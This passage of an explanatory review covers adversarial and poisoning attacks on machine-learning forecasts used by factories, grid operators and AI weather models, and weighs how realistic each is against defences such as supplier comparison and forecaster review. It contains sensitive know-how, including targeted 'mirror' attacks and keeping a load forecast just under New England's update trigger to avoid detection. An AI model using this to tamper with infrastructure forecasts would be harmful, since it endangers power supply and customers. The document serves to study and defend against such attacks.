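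Liu describes the price forecasts that lead to a given corner of the feasible region as a cone. Doubling every price keeps a forecast inside its cone, so the plan stays the same. Liu also gives an upper limit on decision loss, equal to the size of the forecast error multiplied by the width of the feasible region. If the forecast was exactly right before the attack, a tiny change can therefore flip the plan only when the two plans cost almost the same.

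The factory is more exposed to an attack when its forecast is already wrong. Suppose the forecast before the attack is €79 and €81, while the true prices are still €60 and €100. The factory picks the right plan, but the forecast prices are only €2 apart. Raising the lower one by €2 and lowering the higher one by €2 now flips the plan and costs the factory the full €40.

### Factories that follow German power prices

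Demand response means moving electricity use to hours when power is cheap. A factory that does this plans around a price forecast. Kortmann and Cramer simulated what a corrupted forecast would cost such a factory. Their neural network predicts the next day's 24 hourly prices on the German market from the previous day's prices and from forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. They trained it on data from 2023 and 2024, except for November 2024, which they kept for testing.

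The simulated factory normally draws 1 MW and can drop to half of that. It can store three hours' worth of product, and it must make the same amount every day. Kortmann and Cramer varied its spare capacity from 5 to 50 per cent. Following the unaltered forecasts cut the electricity bill by 3.2 per cent with the least spare capacity and 8.3 per cent with the most, compared with running at a constant rate.

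The attacker has white-box access to the price model and can change each input by up to ε, where ε = 1 is roughly one standard deviation. Kortmann and Cramer compared an untargeted attack with the targeted attack described earlier, their "mirror attack", which is designed to flip the day's price curve.

The untargeted attack changed the forecast two to three times as much as the mirror attack but did less financial harm. With ε at 0.5, the largest budget tested, the mirror attack eliminated the savings from demand response, while the untargeted attack left more than 70 per cent of them.

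The corner argument explains this result. The untargeted attack tended to raise or lower the whole day's prices together. This factory uses the same total energy every day, so adding €50 to every hourly price adds the same amount to the cost of every plan, and the cheapest plan stays the cheapest. The mirror attack kept the average price about the same but changed which hours looked cheap. Kortmann and Cramer also found that the mirror attack changed more of the variables that define the chosen corner.

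Kortmann and Cramer judged that a person would easily notice the altered inputs above ε = 0.1. At that level, about 90 per cent of the savings remained. Factories with more spare capacity lost more money but kept about the same share of their savings.

They then modelled four real types of electrolysis plant. The table shows each plant's savings for November 2024 and how much the mirror attack added to its costs.

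| Plant | Savings without an attack | Added cost at ε = 0.1 | Added cost at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

At ε = 0.1, the plants kept 93 to 96 per cent of their savings. At ε = 0.5, the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore the forecast and run at a constant rate. The hydrogen plant can also shut down completely, an on-off choice that an ordinary linear programme can't represent, but the attacks affected it in much the same way.

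The reassuring result depends on how large a change must be before someone notices it. Kortmann and Cramer judged this by eye and illustrated it with plots for a single day, 29 November 2024. They didn't test a detector or ask plant staff to look for the changes. Their plots show the altered inputs next to the originals, but a factory would normally see only the altered ones, and a wind forecast that is too high by a fifth of a standard deviation might look ordinary. But the original data are public, so a factory could catch even a tiny change by checking its feed against a second copy, unless the attacker had altered the source.

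The position of the line matters because the damage grows faster than the attack budget, ε. For the hydrogen plant, raising ε fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, increased the added cost 19-fold.

Kortmann and Cramer also assume white-box access, which probably overstates what an outsider could do. But the mirror attack doesn't account for the factory's storage or other limits, and they expect a better-designed attack could do more harm. The 90 per cent figure therefore describes one fairly simple attack and isn't a guaranteed minimum.

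The attack's effect also depends on the time of year. When Kortmann and Cramer repeated the mirror attack for every month of 2024 with ε at 0.5, the factory's savings from demand response fell to around zero in winter but remained positive in summer. Solar power strongly shapes summer prices, and the attack could not easily reverse that pattern.

### When the attacker needs to know the decision rule

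An attacker who can move a forecast a long way may not need to know the decision rule. Cutting a storm probability from 0.60 to 0.01 would stop almost anyone from preparing. Knowing the threshold helps when the attacker can make only small changes, because they can choose days when the forecast is already close to it and move the forecast no further than necessary. An attacker targeting the shop only needs to know that shortages cost it more than surpluses.

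An attacker targeting a schedule needs to know which differences between hours matter. The mirror attack relied only on the general knowledge that factories buy power when it looks cheap. A grid operator is vulnerable to a simpler attack, because unit commitment, the choice of which power stations to run, depends on the level of demand. Lowering a load forecast by the same amount in every hour can leave too few stations running. Chen and colleagues could therefore disrupt a simulated grid by attacking the load forecast alone.

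*Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), a review, describes an attack that corrupts renewable energy forecasts by altering weather data from outside suppliers. The attacker chooses the changes that maximise the resulting economic cost and carbon emissions.

Decision loss is harder to target than forecast error. Inside a cone, a slight change to the forecast leaves the plan and its cost unchanged, so the gradient of the loss is zero. At the edge of the cone, the loss can jump. The gradient therefore doesn't show which changes to the forecast would increase the loss, and an attacker who wants to use the gradient methods described earlier needs a smooth approximation of the loss.

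An outsider may also work out a hidden forecasting model from the decisions it leads to. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) describes an attack that searches for the points where the decision changes and uses them to reconstruct the model. The reconstruction doesn't always succeed, because many models can lead to the same decisions. The proposed defence adds randomness to decisions only near the points where they change, which keeps the extra cost small.

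### Models trained on decision loss

Most forecasting models learn to minimise forecast error. Decision-focused learning instead trains a model to minimise decision loss, usually through a smooth approximation of that loss. The resulting model can make inaccurate forecasts that still lead to good decisions.

Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, tested ten decision-focused methods and a model trained in the usual way against two attacks, one designed to increase forecast error and the other to increase decision loss. Both attacks used the one-step method FGSM. The three tasks were finding the shortest path across maps from a computer game, choosing investments, and selecting half-hour periods on the Irish electricity market. In the electricity task, each of the day's 48 periods had a known weight and a value that the model had to predict, and the aim was to pick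 the most valuable set within a weight limit.

On the electricity task, the models that made the best decisions on clean data held up best against the attack on forecast error but worst against the attack on decision loss. The models that made the worst decisions showed the opposite pattern. Neither attack did much harm on the other two tasks. Farhat's explanation is that the models for those tasks also made accurate predictions, while the electricity models reached good decisions from predictions that were far off.

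This result is suggestive, but the experiment can't show whether decision-focused training makes a model more vulnerable. Farhat didn't attack the decision loss of the conventionally trained model, because that model had no smooth approximation of the loss to attack. Farhat attacked each of the other models using its own approximation, so a poor approximation could make a model look robust. If a model already makes bad decisions, an attack also has less room to make them worse.

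Corrupted training data can also lead to worse decisions. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, added random noise to a fifth of 400 training examples for a route-finding task and kept 100 further examples clean. Their method estimates how each training example affects decisions on the clean data, then gives less weight to the harmful ones. It removed 39 per cent of the decision loss caused by the noise. Training the noisy-data model further on the clean examples to reduce decision loss removed none of it. In a separate test with a small neural network, the same reweighting method made decisions slightly worse than no reweighting, though a simpler version helped.

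Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026), in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, changed the training so that each plan's cost includes the largest increase that input errors within a set limit could cause. This discourages plans that depend heavily on the forecast being right. They tested the method on sending goods at the lowest cost across a simulated network with 10 nodes and 30 links. With corrupted inputs, average decision loss was 10.3, compared with 32.5 for standard decision-focused training. Making every predicted cost pessimistic, without changing how the method evaluated plans, did worse than standard training on this network but better on a larger one.

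The input errors in that test were random, though some were several times the size of the true reading. An attacker would choose errors that make the plan expensive, so the improvement might be smaller against a deliberate attack.

Average decision loss can also hide rare mistakes that cause very large losses, and an attacker would look for these. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) therefore trains models to reduce the average of the largest losses rather than of all losses. *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (2026) trains a model on costs that an opponent has altered. That opponent changes the real cost of using parts of a network, whereas an attacker who falsifies a forecast leaves the real costs unchanged.

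## Electricity demand and generation forecasts

Grid operators match supply to demand in two steps. The day before, they decide which power plants will run (unit commitment). On the day, they divide the actual demand among those plants, using the cheapest first (dispatch). A false load forecast misleads operators during unit commitment, which leads to extra costs or a shortage during dispatch.

Chen and colleagues write unit commitment as a search for the cheapest schedule that meets these conditions:

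- Total output equals forecast demand in every hour.
- Each running plant stays between its minimum and maximum output.
- No plant raises or lowers its output faster than its ramping limit.
- A plant that starts or stops stays on or off for a minimum time.

A reserve requirement adds spare capacity on top of the forecast. Dispatch is then a simpler problem that uses the actual demand and the previous day's on-off choices. If the running plants can't meet demand, the simulation sheds load.

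### Too much plant or too little

Suppose plant A can produce up to 600 MW at €30 per megawatt-hour. Plant B produces between 150 and 400 MW at €50, costs €10,000 to start and needs a day's notice. The operator keeps a reserve of 3 per cent of forecast demand.

If demand is 560 MW for four hours, plant A can meet it alone for €67,200. An attacker who raises the forecast by 10 per cent, to 616 MW, makes the operator start plant B too. Plant B must then produce at least 150 MW that plant A could have made more cheaply, which adds €3,000 an hour. Nobody loses power, but with the start-up cost, the bill rises by €22,000, or about a third.

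Now suppose demand will be 640 MW, so the operator needs both plants. If the attacker lowers the forecast by 10 per cent, to 576 MW, plant A appears to cover both demand and reserve. On the day, the grid is 40 MW short. Over four hours, customers go without 160 MWh. At an assumed cost to them of €10,000 per MWh, the loss is €1.6 million.

Ramping limits can cause a shortage even when there is enough capacity. If plant A can add only 50 MW an hour and demand climbs from 480 to 560 MW in one hour, plant A falls 30 MW behind while still below its maximum. A forecast that flattens the morning rise could therefore cause a shortage without changing the day's predicted peak.

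The damage also varies widely from hour to hour. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (2022) simulated an attack with a 3 per cent budget on a model of the Texas grid and found that the attack's hourly cost clustered around two levels, probably because most errors leave the same plants running, while a few change the schedule.

### The Swiss experiments

Chen and colleagues were the first to trace how an attack on a load forecast affects these decisions. They trained three neural networks on hourly Swiss demand from 2015 to 2017 and on day-ahead weather forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel. The attacker could change each temperature by up to 4°F (2.2°C) and either trained a stand-in model or queried the real one, the two black-box methods described earlier. The table shows the average forecast error.

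| Model | No attack | Stand-in model | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network with longer memory) | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to schedule plants in a simulated grid with seven generators, a total capacity of 11,900 MW and no transmission limits. Demand ranged from about 6,500 to 9,500 MW, and the reserve was 3 per cent of forecast demand. Over 70 days, attacks that lowered the forecast caused load shedding on 19 days (27 per cent) with the stand-in model and 22 days (31 per cent) with queries. The scheduled plants also failed to keep up with rising demand on 90 per cent of days with the stand-in model and 86 per cent with queries.

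Attacks that raised the forecast increased operating costs. Small temperature changes added little beyond extra start-up costs. Larger ones sometimes led to a completely different schedule, and on some days the extra cost equalled that of four to five hours of normal operation, or about a fifth of the day's bill.

The paper doesn't give the rate of load shedding or ramping failures without an attack. This matters most for ramping, because a grid that fails on nine days in ten may have plants that ramp too slowly even on ordinary days. The same group's follow-up, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, reports no load shedding with unaltered forecasts. But its simulated grids had more than 1.5 times the capacity needed for the yearly peak, while the first experiment's had about 1.25 times. The attacks probably caused most of the load shedding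 in the first experiment, but the follow-up can't show how much would have occurred without them.

The small reserve explains much of the result. With a reserve of 3 per cent, the running plants are certain to cover real demand only if the forecast is no more than 2.9 per cent too low (0.03 ÷ 1.03). A forecast that is 10 per cent too low on a 9,000 MW day guarantees only 8,343 MW of running capacity, which could leave the grid 657 MW short. Plants add capacity in large blocks, so more is often running than the rule requires, which is probably why most attacked days passed without load shedding.

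The Swiss models also reacted strongly to temperature. A change of 4°F moved the forecast by more than 1,000 MW, over a tenth of demand. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states and Washington, D.C., found that each degree Fahrenheit changes demand in its area by between 400 and 2,600 MW, with the largest effect on hot days (PJM, 2023). At the top of that range, four degrees would change demand by 10,400 MW, about 7 per cent of the summer peak that PJM expected in 2025. Switzerland and PJM's area differ, but the comparison suggests that the attack partly exploited quirks in the models and not just the real effect of weather on demand.

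The follow-up added transmission lines, whose limited capacity can leave one area short of power while another has plenty. It used two standard IEEE test grids. On the smaller one, with 14 connection points (buses), the attacker chose which local demand forecasts to corrupt. An attacker who knew the grid's layout looked for lines and generators close to their limits, tried raising and lowering the nearby forecast, and kept whichever change was more likely to alter the schedule.

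An attacker who knew the grid and made changes of up to 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Corrupting one local forecast was enough on more than 40 days. Attackers who picked locations at random also caused load shedding, though they generally had to corrupt more forecasts. The spare capacity didn't prevent this, because the simulated operator never started another plant after the day-ahead schedule. The researchers showed only one day on the larger grid, which had 118 buses. Corrupting a handful of forecasts that day overloaded lines and led to load shedding.

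### Blocking the weather data

An attacker may find it easier to block data than to change it. Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, simulated an attacker who could withhold up to six weather readings: pressure, cloud, humidity, temperature, wind direction and wind speed. The operator replaced each missing reading with either its long-term average or zero on a scale from 0 to 1, which is roughly the lowest value on record. Because the forecasting network was small, Xu and Teng could calculate exactly which readings the attacker should block.

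Blocking three readings, which the operator then replaced with averages, usually did as much damage as blocking all six. For some hours, no combination of missing readings could lower the forecast. When the attacker wanted a low forecast, the more dangerous direction, blocking readings moved the forecast further than altering every reading by any amount the researchers considered realistic. When the attacker wanted a high forecast, blocking worked about as well as altering every reading by a tenth of its range.

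This probably overstates the danger for a large grid. The model used only weather and the calendar, without recent demand, so it depended heavily on the missing data. Its average error without an attack was 6.07 per cent, around four times that of the Swiss models. Operators can also fill a gap with another supplier's data or keep the previous forecast, and a missing feed is much easier to notice than a slightly wrong one. Training the model on examples with missing readings generally cut the attack's effect by more than half, but raised the error without an attack to about 6.9 per cent.

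### Wind, solar and inertia

Conventional plants must meet total demand minus wind and solar output. Raising a wind forecast by 500 MW therefore has the same effect on their schedule as lowering a demand forecast by 500 MW.

*On Vulnerability of Renewable Energy Forecasting* (2023) tested the attack on renewable energy forecasts mentioned earlier, using a 30-bus test grid. According to the review *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, changing the weather data by 10 per cent more than tripled the average error of the solar forecast and cost over $700 per ten minutes on average, which would come to about $100,000 a day. In some simulations, the grid collapsed. The review points out that weather forecasts are public, so a defender could easily notice the change.

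The review also describes an attack on wind speed forecasts for up to three hours ahead, in which changing the weather data by 5 per cent moved the forecast by more than 60 per cent. Over much of a turbine's working range, power rises with the cube of wind speed, so a forecast speed 60 per cent too low would imply only 6 per cent of the real output. The review criticises the experiment for not explaining how such small changes had such a large effect. An operator could also detect an error of that size by comparing such a short-range forecast with the wind farms' current output.

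Grid operators also forecast inertia, the energy stored in the heavy spinning parts of generators and motors. When a large plant fails, this energy slows the fall in the grid's frequency and gives other plants time to respond. On a 50 Hz grid, the initial rate of fall is

rate = 50 × power lost ÷ (2 × stored energy)

Heylen and Teng explain that operators have to decide ahead of time how much backup to buy, so both cost and security depend on the inertia forecast. If a grid has 100 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, losing 1 gigawatt (GW) of generation makes the frequency fall by 0.25 Hz per second. An operator who expected 125 gigawatt-seconds would have planned for 0.20 Hz per second and might have bought too little fast backup. Britain's operator, NESO, also pays plants to provide inertia and publishes the average daily price in *System Inertia Cost*.

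In *Vulnerability and Impact of Machine Learning-Based Inertia Forecasting*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) attacked inertia forecasts in a model of the British grid. Their attacker altered the demand and generation forecasts that the inertia model uses, seeking to raise operating costs as much as possible while changing the inertia forecast as little as possible. According to the review, altering those inputs by 5 per cent raised the inertia forecast's error by only 2 to 3 per cent. A check on forecast accuracy could therefore easily miss such an attack.

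### Poisoned dispatch tools

Dispatch on a real grid must also respect the limits of transmission lines. Operators calculate it by solving a problem called optimal power flow, often every 15 minutes. Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate the usual solvers and answer near-instantly, and these networks are a new target for data poisoning.

In *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) poisoned three such tools for a 200-bus test grid. The penalty method adds a penalty during training when the network's answer breaks a limit. DC3 gets part of the answer from the network, calculates the rest from the physical equations and then takes up to ten steps to correct any violations. LOOP-LC converts the network's output into a schedule that obeys every limit.

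The attacker changed the demand figures in the training data by up to 75 per cent to make the tools schedule more generation than necessary. The table shows how far each tool's answer was from the best one and, on average, from any schedule that obeys the limits.

| Tool | Distance from best answer, clean | Poisoned | Distance from a workable schedule, clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty method | 11% | 220% | 0.06 | 29.95 |
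| DC3 | 2% | 277% | 0.10 | 33.26 |
| LOOP-LC | 4% | 11% | 0 | 0 |

An operator could catch the limit violations in the first two tools' schedules by checking each proposed schedule against the limits, which is much quicker than finding the best schedule. That check wouldn't catch LOOP-LC's error, because its poisoned schedules were workable but more expensive.

The setup favoured the attacker, who knew the dataset and roughly how the network was designed. There were only 200 examples. A 75 per cent change in recorded demand would be obvious on most grids, but Agah and colleagues argue that it was hard to see in their data because most values were very small. They also note that weaknesses like this are holding back adoption of these tools. In *Data Poisoning*, a review of attacks on power grids, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) found much less research on poisoning than on evasion, which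 they attribute to an assumption that training data is secure.

### From a false temperature to a blackout

The route from altered temperatures to customers losing power depends on five assumptions:

1. The operator relies on a weather feed that the attacker can alter.
2. Nobody compares that feed with a second supplier's.
3. The operator doesn't start more plants when demand turns out higher than forecast.
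4. The reserve is too small to cover the gap.
5. No forecaster notices the error and corrects it.

Even if all five hold, the result is load shedding, a controlled power cut for some customers. A wider blackout would also require the controlled cuts to fail, or one failure to trigger others.

Large American grid operators use weather forecasts from more than one company. PJM takes a weighted average of three companies' forecasts and adjusts the weights according to each company's recent performance. If the weights are equal and an attacker lowers one company's forecast by 4°F, the average falls by 1.33°F. On a hot day, that would lower the load forecast by about 3,500 MW, or 2 per cent of peak demand, compared with 7 per cent if PJM relied on that company alone. New England's operator also uses three companies.

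Using weather data from more locations reduces the influence of a false reading at any one of them. ISO New England's *ISO-NE weather forecast improvements aid grid operations* (2023) describes a planned move from 8 cities to 23. Adding locations doesn't help if the attacker controls a supplier's whole feed, and using three suppliers doesn't help much if they all start from the same corrupted observations or the same weather model.

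Comparing suppliers' forecasts, as described earlier for New England, would probably expose a large error. A smaller one is harder to catch because forecasts often differ by a degree or two without any tampering, and ISO New England's procedure leaves the forecaster to judge how much disagreement matters. An attacker could wait for a day when the suppliers already disagree and alter one forecast to widen the gap slightly.

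The assumption that nobody starts more plants is the least realistic part of the Swiss simulations. PJM updates its load forecast every hour. It also makes a five-minute forecast that starts from recently measured demand, so false temperatures lose influence as real demand figures arrive. In New England, a lasting gap of more than 400 MW triggers an update. That is about 2 per cent of the expected winter peak of 20,056 MW reported in VermontBiz's *New England expected to have sufficient electricity supplies this winter*. At that peak, the 9 to 13 per cent errors in the Swiss experiments would be 1,800 to 2,600 MW. An update may come too late to start a slow plant, but some gas and hydroelectric plants can start within minutes.

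The reserve in the Swiss simulation was also unusually small. It was never more than about 285 MW, yet one of the seven generators could produce 1,500 MW. Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues note that most operators require their grids to survive the loss of any one large component. A real grid with such a generator would therefore normally hold much more reserve. But that reserve is meant for breakdowns, and if a false forecast uses it up, the grid is exposed to the next plant failure.

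Some of these safety margins are shrinking. PJM expected about 179,200 MW of capacity for a forecast peak of 154,000 MW in summer 2025. But The Intelligencer's *PJM forecast shows its ready for summer demand* (2025) reported that, for the first time, PJM's annual assessment found that available capacity might fall short of required reserves if demand set a record. For the winter of 2025–26, PJM expected a margin of 7,500 MW, down from 8,700 MW a year earlier. With less spare capacity, operators have fewer ways to recover from a bad forecast. On the tightest days, though, they call on nearly every plant, so a forecast that was too low would leave fewer useful plants switched off.

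People still adjust and review forecasts produced by machine learning. Like New England, PJM combines neural networks with methods that look for similar past days. Its control room staff change the forecast throughout their shifts, and PJM (2025) describes operators preparing for several possible scenarios. In New England, a second forecaster or analyst reviews the forecast every day. None of the experiments above tested whether a working forecaster could spot an attack, so it is unknown how often these checks would catch one.

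In Britain and most of continental Europe, power companies rather than the grid operator largely decide which plants to run, based on what they have sold. The operator then pays for changes to keep the system in balance. Corrupting the operator's forecast would affect those later purchases, but it wouldn't directly affect which plants the companies choose to run that day. An attacker who wanted to leave too few plants running would have to mislead many companies at once, perhaps through a weather supplier they share. The American evidence doesn't show whether European operators compare their suppliers as carefully as American operators do.

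PJM's day-ahead market has a similar buffer because it uses the demand that buyers bid for rather than PJM's own load forecast, though PJM does use that forecast in unit commitment. New England's market includes the operator's forecast, so an inflated forecast there can raise costs more directly.

### The harm that remains plausible

Extra cost is the most plausible harm on a large grid. An attacker could keep New England's load forecast about 300 MW too high, which is below the 400 MW trigger and only 1.5 per cent of the winter peak. The Swiss models made average errors of that size without any attack. Customers would pay for plants they didn't need, and on any one day the attack would look like normal forecast error. An error that was always in the same direction would be easier to find, through New England's seven-day accuracy checks or PJM's daily reviews of forecast performance.

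A low forecast could also lead operators to make bad decisions further in advance. PJM uses its load forecasts when deciding whether plants and transmission lines can shut down for maintenance. If a false forecast of mild weather led PJM to approve too many shutdowns, some of that equipment couldn't return in time even if the forecast were corrected on the day.

Load shedding is more plausible on small grids with few suppliers, little reserve and nobody to check the forecast overnight. It is also more plausible just after a blackout, when operators reconnect customers in stages. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated this on a local network with 123 buses, parts of which restart as small separate grids.

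Demand after a blackout is unusually high because heaters and refrigerators all switch on together. If normal demand is P₀, Chao and colleagues model it as

P(t) = P₀ × (1 + a × e^(−(t − t₀)/τ))

Here t₀ is the time when power returns, a is the size of the initial surge and τ controls how quickly it fades. If a is 1 and τ is one hour, demand starts at twice the normal level and is still 37 per cent above normal an hour later.

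Chao and colleagues simulated an attacker who changed only the few weather readings with the most influence on the load forecast. They made a restoration plan from the false forecast and tested it against the real demand. At some stages, the small grids couldn't supply the customers they were due to reconnect, or couldn't raise their output fast enough, and some critical customers stayed without power. In the simulation, operators follow the plan as written. But even if operators noticed the error, their only option might be to reconnect fewer customers, because a small grid that is restarting has few other plants to draw power from.

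## Can an AI weather forecast be steered?

The attacks on load forecasts alter weather data on its way to the power company. An attacker could instead alter the observations that the weather forecast starts from. This would be harder, but everyone who uses the forecast would get the same false information, and comparing forecasts from different suppliers might not expose it.

### From scattered observations to a starting grid

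A global forecast starts from an estimate of the current temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at points on a three-dimensional grid of the atmosphere. Instruments don't measure most of those points directly. Data assimilation fills the gaps by combining new observations with a forecast made a few hours earlier, which meteorologists call the background. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) puts the number of observations in the tens of millions.

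For a single temperature, the method amounts to a weighted average. Write b for the background, y for the observation, and σ_b and σ_o for their typical errors:

estimate = b + K × (y − b), where K = σ_b² ÷ (σ_b² + σ_o²)

Suppose the background is 20°C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 22°C with a typical error of 2 degrees. Then K is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the estimate is 20.4°C. An attacker who raises the reading by another degree raises the estimate by only 0.2 degrees. Real systems calculate all the values together, so each observation also shifts nearby grid points, and the estimate at each point combines many observations.

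A physics-based model takes this grid and solves the equations of motion, heat and moisture in short time steps. An AI model instead learns to predict the grid 6 to 24 hours later in a single step. It usually trains on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made by data assimilation, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. For a longer forecast, it takes its own output as the next input. These models beat the best physics-based ones on many measures and need far less computing power. Most still start from an assimilated grid, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026).

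### How GenCast builds a forecast

GenCast, an AI model from Google, takes the two latest grids, 12 hours apart, and predicts the next one. It starts with random noise, and a neural network guided by the two known grids removes a little of the noise at a time, in about 40 steps. The result is a plausible change in the weather over the next 12 hours, which GenCast adds to the latest grid. Different starting noise gives a different forecast, so repeated runs form an ensemble.

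This design is harder to attack. A two-day forecast takes four 12-hour steps, or about 160 passes through the network, and calculating slopes back through all of them would take too much computing. The noise also differs in every run, so a change to the inputs that works once may fail the next time.

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, avoided both problems by using only two denoising passes for each 12-hour step, one starting from a high noise level and one from a lower level. Their attack picks the levels at random, calculates the slopes through this shortened version, adjusts the inputs and repeats the process 50 times with fresh noise. The researchers then ran the altered inputs through GenCast itself.

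### False storms over 100 cities

The attacker in this experiment knows GenCast's parameters, can change both input grids, and picks a target, such as the lowest wind speed around London in two days. For each variable, the changes must average zero across the globe, and their standard deviation must stay below a limit.

Imgrund and colleagues randomly picked 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban areas and a time in 2022 for each. They tried to raise the wind, temperature and rainfall forecasts for each area two days ahead. The grid had one-degree spacing and more than five million values. They counted a change as extreme if it matched the top 1 per cent of yearly record departures from normal weather, averaged over the globe.

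| | Wind speed | Temperature | Rain in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change at the full budget | 30.7 m/s | 24.6°C | 221 mm |
| Increase in noise needed for an extreme | about 0.08% | about 0.08% | under 0.05% |
| Effect left without the two-pass shortcut | 59% | 72% | 34% |

The last row compares the full attack with one that uses a single denoising pass, as GenCast's training does. Two earlier attacks on similar models also use a single pass. Neither could produce extreme wind or rain within the budget, and only one could produce extreme temperatures.

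A forecaster would probably question a forecast that had jumped by 24.6 degrees since the previous run. The smaller changes are more worrying, because an attacker could produce an extreme but believable forecast with a third of the allowed noise. These figures are averages and don't show how often the attack succeeded. Attacks on places far from the equator needed slightly more noise, which Imgrund and colleagues suspect is because grid points lie closer together near the poles.

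Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, repeated the attack but let it change only temperature and wind, in one grid instead of two. They tried to remove rain from the forecast 12 hours later. Across all 219 extreme rainfall events they found in the 2022 data, the attack cut the forecast rain in the target area by 95 per cent on average. The original result therefore doesn't depend on controlling every variable, at least over this shorter period.

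### How small is 0.25 per cent?

Imgrund and colleagues limited the increase in noise to 0.25 per cent of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the error of the short-range forecast used in data assimilation. They estimated that error by comparing GenCast's 12-hour forecasts with the grids that followed. If the typical background error for temperature is 1 degree, the limit, read literally, allows typical changes of 0.0025 degrees.

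However, Ueyama and colleagues give the limit in the original code as 0.07 in normalised units. The two figures agree if 0.07 is a fraction of the background error and 0.25 per cent is the rise in total noise. Independent errors add as squares, so a change of 7 per cent raises the total by

√(1 + 0.07²) − 1 ≈ 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent

On this reading, a typical temperature change is 0.07 degrees, 28 times the literal figure. That is still very small for a weather observation, but it matters when judging what one satellite could do.

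The paper also describes the attack as altering less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements. This figure is a noise level, not the share of values altered, because the attack can change values anywhere on the grid. A limit on the standard deviation also allows larger changes in a few places. An attacker who altered only 100 of the 65,160 grid points could change each by about 25 times the limit.

### Hiding a real storm

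Imgrund and colleagues also tried to hide three real events, using the full budget two and a half days before each peak.

Cyclone Amphan hit India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka in May 2020. GenCast correctly predicted its heavy rain, but after the attack the forecast showed no rain in the target area. The false forecast believably showed the storm dropping its rain over the sea and weakening before landfall.

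For the European heat wave of 2006, the attack targeted only the eastern part, but it also removed the forecast heat from neighbouring areas. It lowered forecast temperatures too far, to between 5 and 10°C around the North Sea during a record heat wave. Imgrund and colleagues suggest aiming for a chosen temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the attack lowered the forecast wind near New Orleans and raised it at another point on the coast. The forecast track, which follows the point of lowest pressure, moved to the new location.

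GenCast's training data covers 1979 to 2018, so it includes Katrina and the heat wave but not Amphan or any of the city tests. A model may forecast events in its training data unusually well, so the Katrina and heat wave cases are a poor guide to how GenCast would behave in a new event. Amphan is the fairest test of the three, but one cyclone isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

### Changing only the temperature in FourCastNet

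In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts 20 weather variables in six-hour steps. They tried to make its 24-hour forecast look like the weather expected after 120 hours. Their attack, WAAPO, needs the model's parameters.

The first version of the attack could change every variable without limit, and the false forecast came closer to the target than to the real weather. WAAPO then added four constraints. The attack could change only chosen variables, only inside a chosen region, without exceeding normal maximum values or creating abrupt jumps between neighbouring points. The last two constraints were penalties in the loss function, so the attack could still break them, but doing so increased its loss.

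Changing only the temperature near the ground worked almost as well as changing all the inputs. Limiting the change to South America altered the forecast there, but the result didn't resemble the target. Arif and colleagues think the model mixes local changes with the surrounding weather. They give no success rate, so WAAPO is better evidence that an attacker can disturb a regional forecast than that they can choose the outcome.

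They also compared the altered inputs with random noise of 0.3 standard deviations, which had little effect on FourCastNet in earlier tests. Over the whole grid, the temperature-only change was 0.565 times as large as the noise, and the South American change was 0.105 times as large.

This comparison is misleading because the noise affected all 20 variables everywhere. The temperature-only attack concentrated its whole change in one of the 20 variables, so the typical change to each altered value was 0.565 × 0.3 × √20, or about 0.76 standard deviations. The regional attack altered one variable over about 6 per cent of the grid, so its typical change was about 0.59 standard deviations. Both figures are roughly twice the noise level or more. The standard deviation of temperature over the globe is about 20°C, so a meteorologist ought to notice these changes, which would exceed 10 degrees.

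### Tests with random noise

Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, tested a later, 73-variable version of FourCastNet. They added random noise to the starting grid for Hurricane Florence in September 2018 and ran 30 forecasts at each noise level. The predicted track stayed accurate with noise of up to 10 per cent of each variable's standard deviation. It began to drift at 20 per cent but still went in roughly the right direction at 50 per cent.

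When the model started from a grid filled entirely with random numbers, most variables settled into smooth, weather-like patterns within 84 hours. The model appears to pull unusual inputs back towards the weather it learned in training.

When Lizerbram and colleagues instead added biased noise, shifting all the values of each variable up or down, the forecasts turned to nonsense within a few steps. The smallest shift they tested was 2 per cent of the variable's average. For sea-level pressure, that is about 20 hectopascals over the whole planet, an error any weather service would notice. The attack on GenCast couldn't exploit this weakness because its changes had to average zero.

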